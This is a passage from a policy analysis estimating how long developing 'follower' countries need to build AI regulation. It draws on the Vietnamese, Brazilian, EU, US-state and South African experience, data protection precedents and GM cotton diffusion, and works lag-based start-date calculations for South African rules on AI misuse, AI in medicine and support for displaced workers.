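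Vietnam was much faster. It passed a law on the digital technology industry in mid-2025 that included some principles for AI, and had a separate AI bill ready within three months (Le and Do, *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*). The National Assembly passed the bill on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in use have 12 more months to comply, or 18 if they are used in health care, education or finance (Baker McKenzie, *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook*, 2026).

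The six months in the table understate how long Vietnam took to put its rules into practice. The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* points out that much of the law is a framework that ministries still had to fill in with decrees and circulars. On the day the law took effect, a legal adviser in the country told AFP (2026) that businesses would remain unsure of their obligations until the government issued more guidance. Two days later, the government approved a plan that set ministries' tasks and deadlines. The law was in theory enforceable in March, but companies could reasonably have been unsure exactly what they had to do.

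Brazil has a widely supported AI bill that has not become law. A senator introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate approved it unanimously in December 2024. The lower house missed its planned vote on 27 May 2026 and had not set a new date by late August, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). By then, politicians had postponed the vote until after the October elections.

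Part of Brazil's delay comes from its constitution, which lets only the executive propose new administrative bodies. The first AI bill came from a senator, so it could not validly create the system of regulators it needed. In December 2025, two and a half years after the first bill, the government sent a second one to fix this, and Congress has to combine the two (Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*). If the lower house makes significant changes, the Senate must vote again.

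Brazil did have rules for one urgent use of AI. The Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and can issue binding rules for them, imposed strict requirements on AI in the 2026 campaign. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that companies had to meet these at once, while the general law was still pending in Congress. The court did not have to wait for Congress because it already had the power and the staff to act.

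### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took about a year from bill to enforcement. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, an earlier attempt that the governor vetoed, it took 1.9 years (SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed that September). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but the annual outside audits it requires start only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

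These laws were quicker mainly because they require less. The EU act covers thousands of companies and many uses of AI, while the state laws cover only a handful of very large developers. Those developers mostly have to publish a safety plan and report incidents, so the laws need no technical standards. California also gave enforcement to its attorney general, who already had lawyers and could go to court. New York is setting up a new office inside its financial regulator, and its law takes effect a year after the governor signed it, compared with three months for California's.

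A small follower country could copy the narrow scope, but not all of the advantages. A court in Laos mostly can't enforce its orders against the companies, whereas a US state court can, because they have offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States.

### How data protection laws spread

AI laws are too new to show how long the rest of the world takes to follow the first countries. Data protection laws, which govern how companies and governments handle personal information, are the nearest precedent because they also responded to a computing technology and most of them need a specialist regulator. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has kept a count of these laws.

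| Period | New countries with a law | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 10 |
| 1980s | 10 | 20 |
| 1990s | 20 | 40 |
| 2000s | 40 | 80 |
| 2010s | 62 | 142 |
| 2020 to March 2025 | 30 | 172 |

The figures by decade come from *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020), and the latest total comes from *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025). Gambia's parliament passed what would be the 173rd law in September 2025. Other counts are lower. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, count laws in effect, while Greenleaf counts laws once they are enacted, which probably explains part of the difference.

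Half of the 193 UN member states is 97. There were 80 national data privacy laws at the end of 2009 and about six new ones a year, so the total passed 97 in 2012, some 39 years after Sweden's law. That is close to the median lag of 36 years in WIPO's data on technologies, though for much of those 39 years many countries had few computers and little reason to hurry.

General AI laws could spread faster, since the EU's act covered 27 countries on a single day. For half the world's countries to have such laws, another 70 would need to adopt them. At 6.2 countries a year, the fastest rate for data protection laws, that would take about 11 years, until around 2035.

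### South Africa's 21 years

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act shows where such time can go. The country's law reform commission approved an inquiry in 2000, appointed a committee in 2001 and published its final report in 2009, according to Naude and Papadopoulos, in *Data protection in South Africa*. The government introduced its bill that August. (The regulator's own timeline has Parliament passing it in 2009, but that is the year of its introduction.)

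| Stage | Dates | Length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Law reform inquiry | 2000 to 2009 | 9 |
| Parliament and signature | August 2009 to November 2013 | 4.3 |
| Appointing the regulator's members | November 2013 to late 2016 | 3 |
| Preparing the regulator and bringing the rest of the act into force | Late 2016 to July 2020 | 3.6 |
| Grace year for organisations to comply | July 2020 to July 2021 | 1 |

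Parliament spent part of its four years on the bill in a technical committee that went through it in detail, and the two houses then had to agree on amendments. But almost two-thirds of the time since the bill's introduction came after the president signed it. The sections establishing the regulator took effect in April 2014, but the authorities did not approve a pay grade for its members and ask the National Assembly to begin choosing them until May 2015, according to Striata's *PoPi Act*, a running timeline of the delays.

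South Africa's drafters also paused to look at the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, while it was still in draft, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013, Goes into Effect* (2020). South Africa learned from the EU's work, but because the GDPR was still changing, doing so delayed South Africa's own law.

The regulator issued its first fine in July 2023, two years after it gained the power and 23 years after the inquiry began. It fined the justice department R5 million for ignoring an order to renew its antivirus licences (Mail & Guardian's *Information regulator fines justice department R5 million* (2023)). Fining the department that had brought the bill to Parliament showed unusual independence for a new regulator.

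### What takes the time

Drafting takes longest when a government starts from nothing, as South Africa did. It has to work out what the problem is, which existing laws already cover it and who will object. In parliament, the biggest risk is running out of time. The Korean bills lapsed when the old Assembly's term ended, and the Brazilian one stalled before an election. A government that starts late in a parliamentary term may have to begin again.

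After a general law passes, the detailed requirements still have to be written. The EU left much of this work to standards bodies, and Vietnam left much of it to its ministries. Leaving out the detail gets a law passed sooner, but companies can't comply with requirements that don't exist yet, so the delay comes after the vote instead. The EU's two postponements, of 16 and 12 months, indicate how long this delay can be.

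Staff and money come last, and waiting for them can delay everything else. The EU has far more of both than most governments, yet it was still recruiting for its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, when enforcement began (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The EU also relies on national authorities for most AI systems, and the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on member states naming and funding those authorities.

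Technical skill is scarcer than money. Someone who can test whether a model will help a user break into a power company's network can earn several times a civil service salary working for the company that made the model. A regulator in a small country may need only five such people, but it has to recruit them, and South Africa's experience suggests that settling their pay alone could take a year.

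### What developing countries have so far

General AI laws are still rare outside rich countries. Vietnam and Kazakhstan both passed theirs at the end of 2025, but most governments have only a strategy or a draft. Data protection authorities give a rough idea of how many countries already have a regulator that could take on AI. Business Today's *African Countries Playing Catch-Up in Data Privacy Protection* summarises a report by the payments company Yellow Card, which found that 39 of Africa's 55 countries had a data protection law in 2025 and 34 had also set up an authority. The 21 countries without an authority would have to start where South Africa did in 2013.

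Few developing countries help to write the international rules either. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a United Nations advisory body, looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, took part in all seven initiatives, and 118 countries took part in none.

### International rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, produced the first binding treaty on AI. It set up a committee to study the idea in 2019, adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe may join.

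The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect only after five states, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it. The Budapest Convention took almost three years to get the ratifications it needed. Ratifying the treaty doesn't create a national regulator, and a state that joins still has to pass or adapt its own laws. For a follower country, the treaty's five years of preparation therefore add to the time the country needs to set up its own rules and regulator, unless the two overlap. Governments also have some choice over how they apply the treaty to private companies, and national security is exempt.

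The United Nations moved faster, but the bodies it created cannot issue binding rules. The General Assembly approved a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, then appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel writes a yearly summary of the evidence, which must not prescribe policy. The Assembly set the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026, and its outcome is a summary by the two co-chairs. A free and credible assessment of the evidence may still save months of drafting for a government without AI experts of its own. Such a government can also take part in the dialogue, which is open to every member state.

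Summit declarations are weaker still. In February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, backed a declaration in New Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Safety campaigners told AFP that the text was too general to protect the public.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how quickly AI safety deadlines can be set when only one government and a few companies are involved. The companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. By 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The first deadline is three months after the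 signing, but the commitments are voluntary and no other government is a party.

### Copying a foreign law

Governments often copy each other's laws. Greenleaf (2022) found in *Now 157 Countries* that most of the twelve countries that passed data protection laws in the year to March 2022 drew substantially on the GDPR. They did so partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing to and from the EU, according to CEPA, a policy institute that maps the regulation's spread. Vietnam took many of the concepts in its AI law from the EU's, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, and the bill went from draft to law in about three months.

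It is hard to say how much of that speed came from copying, because Vietnam has a single ruling party and its parliament rarely holds up a government bill. South Africa also drew on foreign models, including the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but its bill spent four years in Parliament. Copying shortens drafting but doesn't help a country appoint a regulator and get it ready, which took South Africa more than six years after the vote.

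A copied law can also go out of date. The EU had replaced the 1995 directive by the time South Africa could enforce its act. In December 2025, Vietnam's parliament passed a law that borrowed from the EU's AI Act. Seven months later, the EU amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems because the supporting standards weren't ready. Vietnam has to write its own guidance or wait for the same standards.

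### Recognising foreign tests

A country without its own testers can accept test results from elsewhere, as medicine regulators routinely do. The World Health Organization shares its full assessment of a medicine with national regulators, which aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve it. A small agency would need much longer to examine the medicine alone.

The EU used a similar shortcut for AI. For 18 months from the amendment's entry into force, testing organisations that already certify products such as medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products before they have qualified under the AI Act. This is evidence that even a rich regulator would rather use existing testers than wait for new ones.

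Countries have much less foreign testing to recognise for frontier models. No institute certifies that a model is safe, and developers mostly choose what outside testers may see before release. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some results, such as its comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills, and any government may use them. A follower country could write a short rule that bars public bodies from buying a model until a named foreign institute has tested it. But test results for AI go out of date faster than those for medicines, because a developer can change a model after the test, and users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Governments may also keep what they find to themselves. Those that knew most about the encryption weaknesses of 2026 shared very little.

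### Relying on the reach of EU law

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Other countries get some of the benefit at no cost. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, which anyone can read. AI-generated pictures must carry machine-readable marks, and a mark made for European users may still be in the file when someone in Ghana receives it.

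Other protections apply only where the law requires them, since companies can offer different products in different places. In 2024, Meta withheld its new image-reading models from the EU because of the regulatory uncertainty there. After the Grok scandal, the social network X, where people used the chatbot, said it would block users from making images of real people in revealing clothing in places where this was illegal. That measure did not protect people in countries without such a law, whatever the EU had decided.

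## Working out when rules must be in place

A country that can't rely on EU law has to decide when to start work on its own rules. It can work out that date from how long new technology takes to reach it and how long the rules take to put in place.

### The procedure

One AI model can cause harms that arrive years apart, so each rule needs its own calculation:

1. Name the harm that the rule should prevent. A planner can put a date on "criminals use an AI model to break into a water company", but not on "AI risk".
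2. Decide which arrival makes the harm possible: first use, widespread use, or the ability to run or build a model at home.
3. Find the date when the technology went on sale in a leading country, or forecast it.
4. Add the low, middle and high lag to that date, which gives three possible arrival dates.
5. Estimate the build time, preferably from the country's own record, and subtract it from each arrival date.

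What remains is the latest date on which work can start:

latest start = release date + lag − build time

Step 2 usually affects the date most. For a typical follower country, the middle estimate of the lag is a few days for first use of a chatbot, but 15 years for most firms to have reorganised their work around AI. Few mistakes in estimating build time would change the date by as much.

Calculating three dates shows how much the decision depends on the forecast. If all three have already passed, a government can act without first resolving the disagreement about lags.

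### Past technologies

Suppose every country had needed 5.3 years to make a rule, as the EU did for general-purpose AI models. The table gives the window for the average country in years, first with WIPO's lags and then with lags counted from when customers could first buy the technology.

| Technology | Lag from invention | Window | Lag from first sale | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 49 | 43.7 | 49 | 43.7 |
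| Mobile phones | 14 | 8.7 | 4 | −1.3 |
| Internet | 6 | 0.7 | 0 | −5.3 |
| 4G | 2 | −3.3 | 2 | −3.3 |

The correction does not change the results for electricity or 4G, because WIPO's dates for them already mark the start of commercial service. For mobile phones, it moves the starting point to the American launch in 1983, which means the average country had to start on a law in about 1982, before the service was on sale. A country among the slowest tenth could still wait almost four years after the launch.

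The corrected figure for the internet is too pessimistic. An American company called The World began selling dial-up access to the public in 1989, which is also WIPO's average arrival date for the internet. But connections in most countries at that time served only universities, so governments had a few more years to put rules in place.

After the correction, electricity is the only one of the four technologies for which the average government had time to watch other countries first. A government that relied on WIPO's uncorrected 14-year lag for mobile phones would have started about ten years too late.

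### South Africa's build time

South Africa's data protection act took 11.9 years from bill to enforcement, but appointing and preparing a new regulator took 6.6 of those years. Without them, the build time would have been 5.3 years, by coincidence the same as the EU's. South Africa's Cybercrimes Act, which the police and courts enforce, took 4.8 years, from February 2017 to December 2021. So 5.3 years is a fair estimate for a rule that an existing South African body can enforce, and 11.9 years for a rule that needs a new one.

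### Three rules for South Africa

One rule would deal with the misuse of strong models available online. It would require suppliers to refuse to help with hacking and let a regulator fine those that didn't. A single user can do the harm, so the trigger is first use. The release date is April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was much better at hacking. South Africans can use ChatGPT, so the lag before first use there is a matter of days. The high estimate of two years assumes that the supplier withholds its strongest abilities from foreign customers.

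Another rule would require AI systems that choose patients' treatment to be tested before hospitals may use them. The trigger is again first use, but a hospital cannot just open a website and start, because medical products normally need national approval. Genetically modified (GM) cotton is a closer precedent than a chatbot, since most governments had to approve it before farmers could plant it. Six countries reached an early level of GM cotton use between 1 and 10 years after the United States, with a median of 5.5 years. Suppose hospitals in a leading country can buy such an AI system from January 2027.

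The last rule would pay and retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Many people would need it only once most firms had reorganised their work, which gives lags of 5, 15 and 40 years from the release of the first model good enough to do much of firms' work. Suppose this model is also released in January 2027.

| Rule | Lag | Arrival | Latest start, 5.3-year build | Latest start, 11.9-year build |
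|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse online | Low and middle: days | April 2026 | December 2020 | May 2014 |
| Misuse online | High: 2 years | April 2028 | December 2022 | May 2016 |
| AI in medicine | Low: 1 year | January 2028 | September 2022 | February 2016 |
| AI in medicine | Middle: 5.5 years | July 2032 | March 2027 | August 2020 |
| AI in medicine | High: 10 years | January 2037 | September 2031 | February 2025 |
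| Support for workers | Low: 5 years | January 2032 | September 2026 | February 2020 |
| Support for workers | Middle: 15 years | January 2042 | September 2036 | February 2030 |
| Support for workers | High: 40 years | January 2067 | September 2061 | February 2055 |

By December 2026, every starting date for the misuse rule had passed. With the low and middle lags, work on the rule had to begin almost two years before ChatGPT existed, when few legislators could have described the harm. No reasonable government could have met that date through ordinary lawmaking.

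The latest start date for the rule on medicine depends on who enforces it. If an existing regulator can do it, that date is March 2027 on the middle estimate. If the country needs a new body, the date passed years ago on all three estimates.

South Africa probably still has time to prepare support for workers. On the middle estimate, the government could wait until 2036 if it uses an existing body, or until 2030 if it wants a new agency. Only the low estimates have passed, and the one for an existing body passed just three months ago.

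### Where South Africa's policy stands

South Africa is still writing an AI policy, which normally comes before a bill. The government published a framework in August 2024 and a full draft on 10 April 2026, with regulations to follow from the 2027/28 financial year, according to Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026). Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list included sources that didn't exist, as SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) described the references as potentially AI-generated.

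In May the department aimed to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By late October the plan was to send the draft to cabinet by March 2027 and invite public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In November the officials rewriting the draft told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act (TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026)).

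If comments and revisions take the rest of 2027 and a bill reaches Parliament in January 2028, an existing regulator could enforce the act from about May 2033, and a new one from about December 2039. On the middle estimates, the rule on medicine would come ten months late with an existing regulator and more than seven years late with a new one. Support for workers would be ready in time with either.

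The government seems to prefer existing bodies. *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) reported in February that the government had chosen to work through several sector regulators instead of a single AI regulator. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government went further after the withdrawal, planning to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy. This should save the years needed to set up a new body, but sectors will move at different speeds, and a strategy is not an enforceable rule.

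### Rules that come too early or too late

The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It holds that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects. Changing the technology later is slow and expensive because factories, skills and other products have come to depend on it. One of his examples of early ignorance is a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

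An early rule can also slow useful adoption. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk in front. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads, but it also applied to the first light petrol cars until a new law exempted them in 1896. The EU's first draft of the AI Act instead covered too little, because it had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

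Lead in petrol, another of Collingridge's examples, shows how delay can make rules harder to impose. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and doctors warned almost at once that lead was poisonous. Refineries and car makers then spent decades designing their fuel and engines around it, so a ban came to threaten both industries. South Africa stopped selling leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country to do so, in 2021.

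AI could become entrenched in the same way. A hospital that has cut staff because software reads its scans can't easily stop using the software, and the company that sells it will lobby against a rule that would take it off the market.

Collingridge's answer was to stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. A hospital following this advice would keep enough trained staff to work without the software for a while. That costs money every year, so a hospital short of funds will be tempted to cut those staff.

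Follower countries can also learn from a leading country before writing their own rules, as India did with its electricity law of 1910. This requires a positive window, so it could work for South African rules on displaced workers but not for rules on a chatbot that reaches Johannesburg and San Francisco on the same day.

The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek suggest learning from the first small groups of users. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), they studied online comments about Google Glass, glasses with a camera, to see how people's ideas of privacy were changing before many people owned a pair. Governments have a similar chance with AI in the years between first use and widespread use. Most working-age South Africans don't use AI yet, so researchers there could already study what happens to the jobs and health of those who do.

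The harm from starting too late or too early depends on the rule. If South Africa starts on support for workers in September 2036, in line with the middle estimate, and the low estimate proves right, the support would take 5.3 years to put in place and begin in 2042, ten years after most firms had reorganised. If it starts now and the high estimate proves right, it will have a law decades before it needs one, written for jobs that may no longer exist by then.

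Starting work doesn't commit a government to passing a law, though. South Africa's law reform inquiry into data protection lasted nine years before any bill reached Parliament. The government could begin a similar inquiry into displaced workers now, at the cost of a few salaries, and delay the vote until there is evidence of job losses. Preparing early makes the most sense when drafting is cheap and an unsuitable law would be expensive.

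For online misuse, acting too late is more dangerous than acting too early, and a narrow rule that applies only to the strongest models would do little harm if it came too soon. In South Africa, people often debate whether any rule slows innovation. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime*, reports that Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, argued in July that governance is a strategic advantage rather than a constraint. The history of GM cotton partly supports her view.

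### How rules changed the spread of GM cotton

A rule can lengthen or shorten the lag, which the calculation so far treats as fixed. In 1996, American farmers began growing GM cotton, which resists insects or weedkiller. In *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, de Grazia, Rada and Graff compared the year GM cotton reached 10% of each country's cotton area, when farmers could easily buy it, with the year it reached 90%.

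| Country | Years behind the United States in reaching 10% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 14 |
| Australia | 1 | 8 |
| South Africa | 2 | 7 |
| China | 4 | 13 |
| Argentina | 7 | 3 |
| India | 9 | 6 |
| Brazil | 10 | 12 |

Australia was only a year behind, although seed usually needs adapting to local soil and pests. Its approval system was voluntary until 2000, which de Grazia and colleagues think sped up the early spread. South Africa had a simple process in which one approval could cover both importing and growing a GM crop. GM cotton covered 80% of its cotton land within five years, compared with about ten years in the United States. WIPO attributes this partly to the approval process, though in its detailed chapter on farming it says only that the process could explain South Africa's speed.

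Regulation can't explain all the differences. Seed prices, pests and the advice available to farmers also varied between countries. WIPO cites both consumers' hesitation and regulators' caution as reasons for slow adoption in the United States.

South Africa's fast start with GM cotton also brought it less than the adoption figures suggest. According to *Contextual appraisal of GM cotton diffusion in South Africa*, large commercial farms grow most of the country's cotton, and both the cotton area and the number of cotton farmers fell sharply after GM seed arrived. GM seed's high share of the remaining crop is therefore weak evidence that small farmers benefited.

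Strict rules can keep a product out of a country. A company typically spends $115 million on bringing a new GM trait to market, about $43 million of it on regulatory approval, so it may not bother with a small country that demands a lot of extra evidence. Most EU countries have banned growing GM crops. Governments have been more willing to let people import GM crops than grow them. Of all the approvals between 1992 and 2024, 74% were for importing GM crops as food or animal feed and 26% were for planting them.

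Rules failed where people could easily get around them. Brazilian farmers imported GM seed before their regulator had approved any. In Pakistan, farmers had informally adopted GM cotton long before official data began in 2010, when it already covered nearly 80% of the cotton area.

Both patterns could appear in medicine. A company that sells AI to hospitals needs contracts, training and someone to hold responsible for mistakes, so it will probably wait for approval, and a clear approval test could bring its product to South Africa sooner. But if the approved product takes ten years to arrive, some doctors will use a general chatbot on their phones instead, and the regulator will know as little about their use of it as Pakistan's regulator did about cotton.

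A government should therefore repeat the calculation once it has drafted its rule. If hospitals can't use a system without approval, they won't get it until the approval process exists, so a late rule mainly delays the benefits. If people can get the same help elsewhere, the lag stays short whatever the rule requires.

Burkina Faso's experience with GM cotton shows the value of decisions that are easy to reverse. Farmers took up the crop quickly from 2008, but gins extracted less fibre from it than from conventional cotton, and the cotton companies planned to return to conventional seed by 2018. They could switch back because farmers bought new seed every year and still knew how to grow conventional cotton.

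### Choices when the window is negative

If the starting date has already passed, a government can still choose among several kinds of action. The times in the table come from past cases.

| Choice | Past case | Time taken | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on suppliers in the producing country | California's SB 53 | 1 year | A foreign legislature |
| International agreement first | Council of Europe treaty on AI | 5 years to open for signature | Many governments |
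| Interim use of existing powers | Blocking of Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | A weekend | One regulator |
| Early law with a review clause | Vietnam's AI law | 6 months | The national parliament |
| Waiting | – | None | Nobody |

*Rules on suppliers.* In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that abilities spread quickly. They therefore want safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for the companies that build the strongest models. As with California's law, one decision would cover every copy of an open-weight model, but follower countries would have no say in it. Licences could also protect large companies from competition.

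*An international agreement first.* In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a way to give follower countries some influence. An international body would certify countries (not companies) whose AI regulation met agreed standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling AI chips to those countries. Civil aviation works similarly, since a country whose air safety oversight falls short can lose access to foreign airports.

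The proposal gives producing countries a reason to comply, but it works only if the United States and China join. South Africa recently saw how hard it can be to get the United States to take part. In 2025, when South Africa held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, the United States boycotted the summit in Johannesburg. Waiting for a treaty would also add years to the build time.

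*Existing powers.* The British government set out this approach in its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which asked existing regulators to apply five common principles without a new law. South Africa's sector model is similar, and several of its laws already apply:

- The Cybercrimes Act makes hacking a crime whatever tool the hacker uses, and bans sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including simulated ones.
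- The data protection act restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if a computer makes them alone.
- The health products regulator licenses makers and importers of medical devices, and the legal definition of a device includes software.

Because of these laws, the starting date has really passed for fewer harms. The police can already prosecute a South African who breaks into a water company with a chatbot's help, but no rule requires the chatbot's supplier to refuse to help.

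Governments can also use existing powers to support workers. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa's labour minister issued a directive creating a wage scheme within the existing unemployment insurance fund, and it began paying out within weeks. But the fund covers only people who have had formal jobs, and about a third of the country's workforce was unemployed even before AI had much effect.

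A weakness of this approach is that regulators can act only within their own powers, so a harm that falls between two regulators may be the responsibility of neither. Regulators may also lack the necessary expertise. For example, a health regulator may have no staff who can test a language model.

*Early laws with review clauses.* The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás defends temporary and experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so lawmakers have to look at the evidence. A milder option is a duty to review the law. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether its lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing.

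A review clause suits a country that has to legislate before it has seen the harm, and is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. But companies may put off investment if the rules could lapse in three years, and a busy parliament may renew a bad law without reading it. Reviews also need the same scarce experts as enforcement.

*Waiting.* Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that courts and general laws can deal with most harms afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly, which gives some support to waiting, but they want governments to use the time to make society more resilient.

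Waiting to make rules is reasonable when the harm builds up gradually and a government can still repair it, as with many job losses. It is much less reasonable when one user can do lasting damage within days of a release. Waiting also depends on courts that work quickly and general laws that reach the supplier, and many follower countries have neither.

For misuse online, South Africa's best first step is to use existing powers, since every other option except doing nothing takes longer or depends on foreigners. It could then pass a short amendment to the Cybercrimes Act, with a duty on suppliers and a review after two or three years, without waiting for the national AI policy. The EU showed in 2026 that an amendment can add a ban in less than a year. For AI in medicine, the health regulator could publish its test requirements before any company applies.

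### Signs that the lag is wrong

A government should check its assumed lags about once a year, because new evidence can move a starting date by a decade. The table lists what South African officials could observe for each rule.

| Rule | Arrival will come sooner than the middle estimate if | Arrival will come later if |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse online, including downloaded copies | Open-weight models match the best closed ones in under four months, or a strong model runs on a home computer | Suppliers keep hacking abilities from South African customers, or Chinese developers stop publishing weights |
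| AI in medicine | Companies apply for approval within a year of the first sale abroad, or surveys find doctors relying on general chatbots | Hospitals in leading countries buy the systems and then stop using them |
| Support for workers | Call centres handle more calls with fewer staff, or banks and insurers stop hiring school leavers | Few American firms have reorganised their work by the early 2030s |

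Figures for widespread use can already correct one estimate. On the middle lag of 12 years, half of South Africa's working-age people would use AI by November 2034. Getting there from 23.1% in early 2026 takes about 3 percentage points a year. According to IT-Online, the share rose from 21.1% in the second half of 2025 to 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026. From the middle of one period to the middle of the other is about four and a half months, so the rate was about 5 points a year:

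- points still to go: 50 − 23.1 = 26.9
- years at the recent rate: 26.9 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 5

Half of the working-age population would then use AI by about early 2031, roughly eight years after ChatGPT's release instead of twelve. One interval is too little to rely on, especially because Microsoft's estimates for phone users are uncertain. If the rate holds for another year, officials should move every rule that depends on mass use three or four years earlier.

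The low estimate of three years to reach half the population was too low for South Africa, where the share was still below a quarter in November 2025. Officials can drop that estimate, but they can't yet drop the low estimates for medicine and jobs.

Informal use is the hardest sign of a technology's arrival to detect. Licensing records can't show how many doctors ask a chatbot about a patient, just as Pakistan's figures left out the first years of GM cotton. An anonymous survey of doctors would cost far less than a new regulator. If it found that a third of them already used general chatbots to choose treatments, then AI would already have arrived in medicine, regardless of which products companies had applied to sell.

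Delays at home change the calculation too. Within about five months, South Africa's target date for public comment on its AI policy moved from January 2027 to some time after March 2027. If the policy keeps slipping at that rate, officials should replace the 5.3-year build time with a longer one, because each month of delay before a bill exists leaves less time to put rules in place, just as a shorter lag would.
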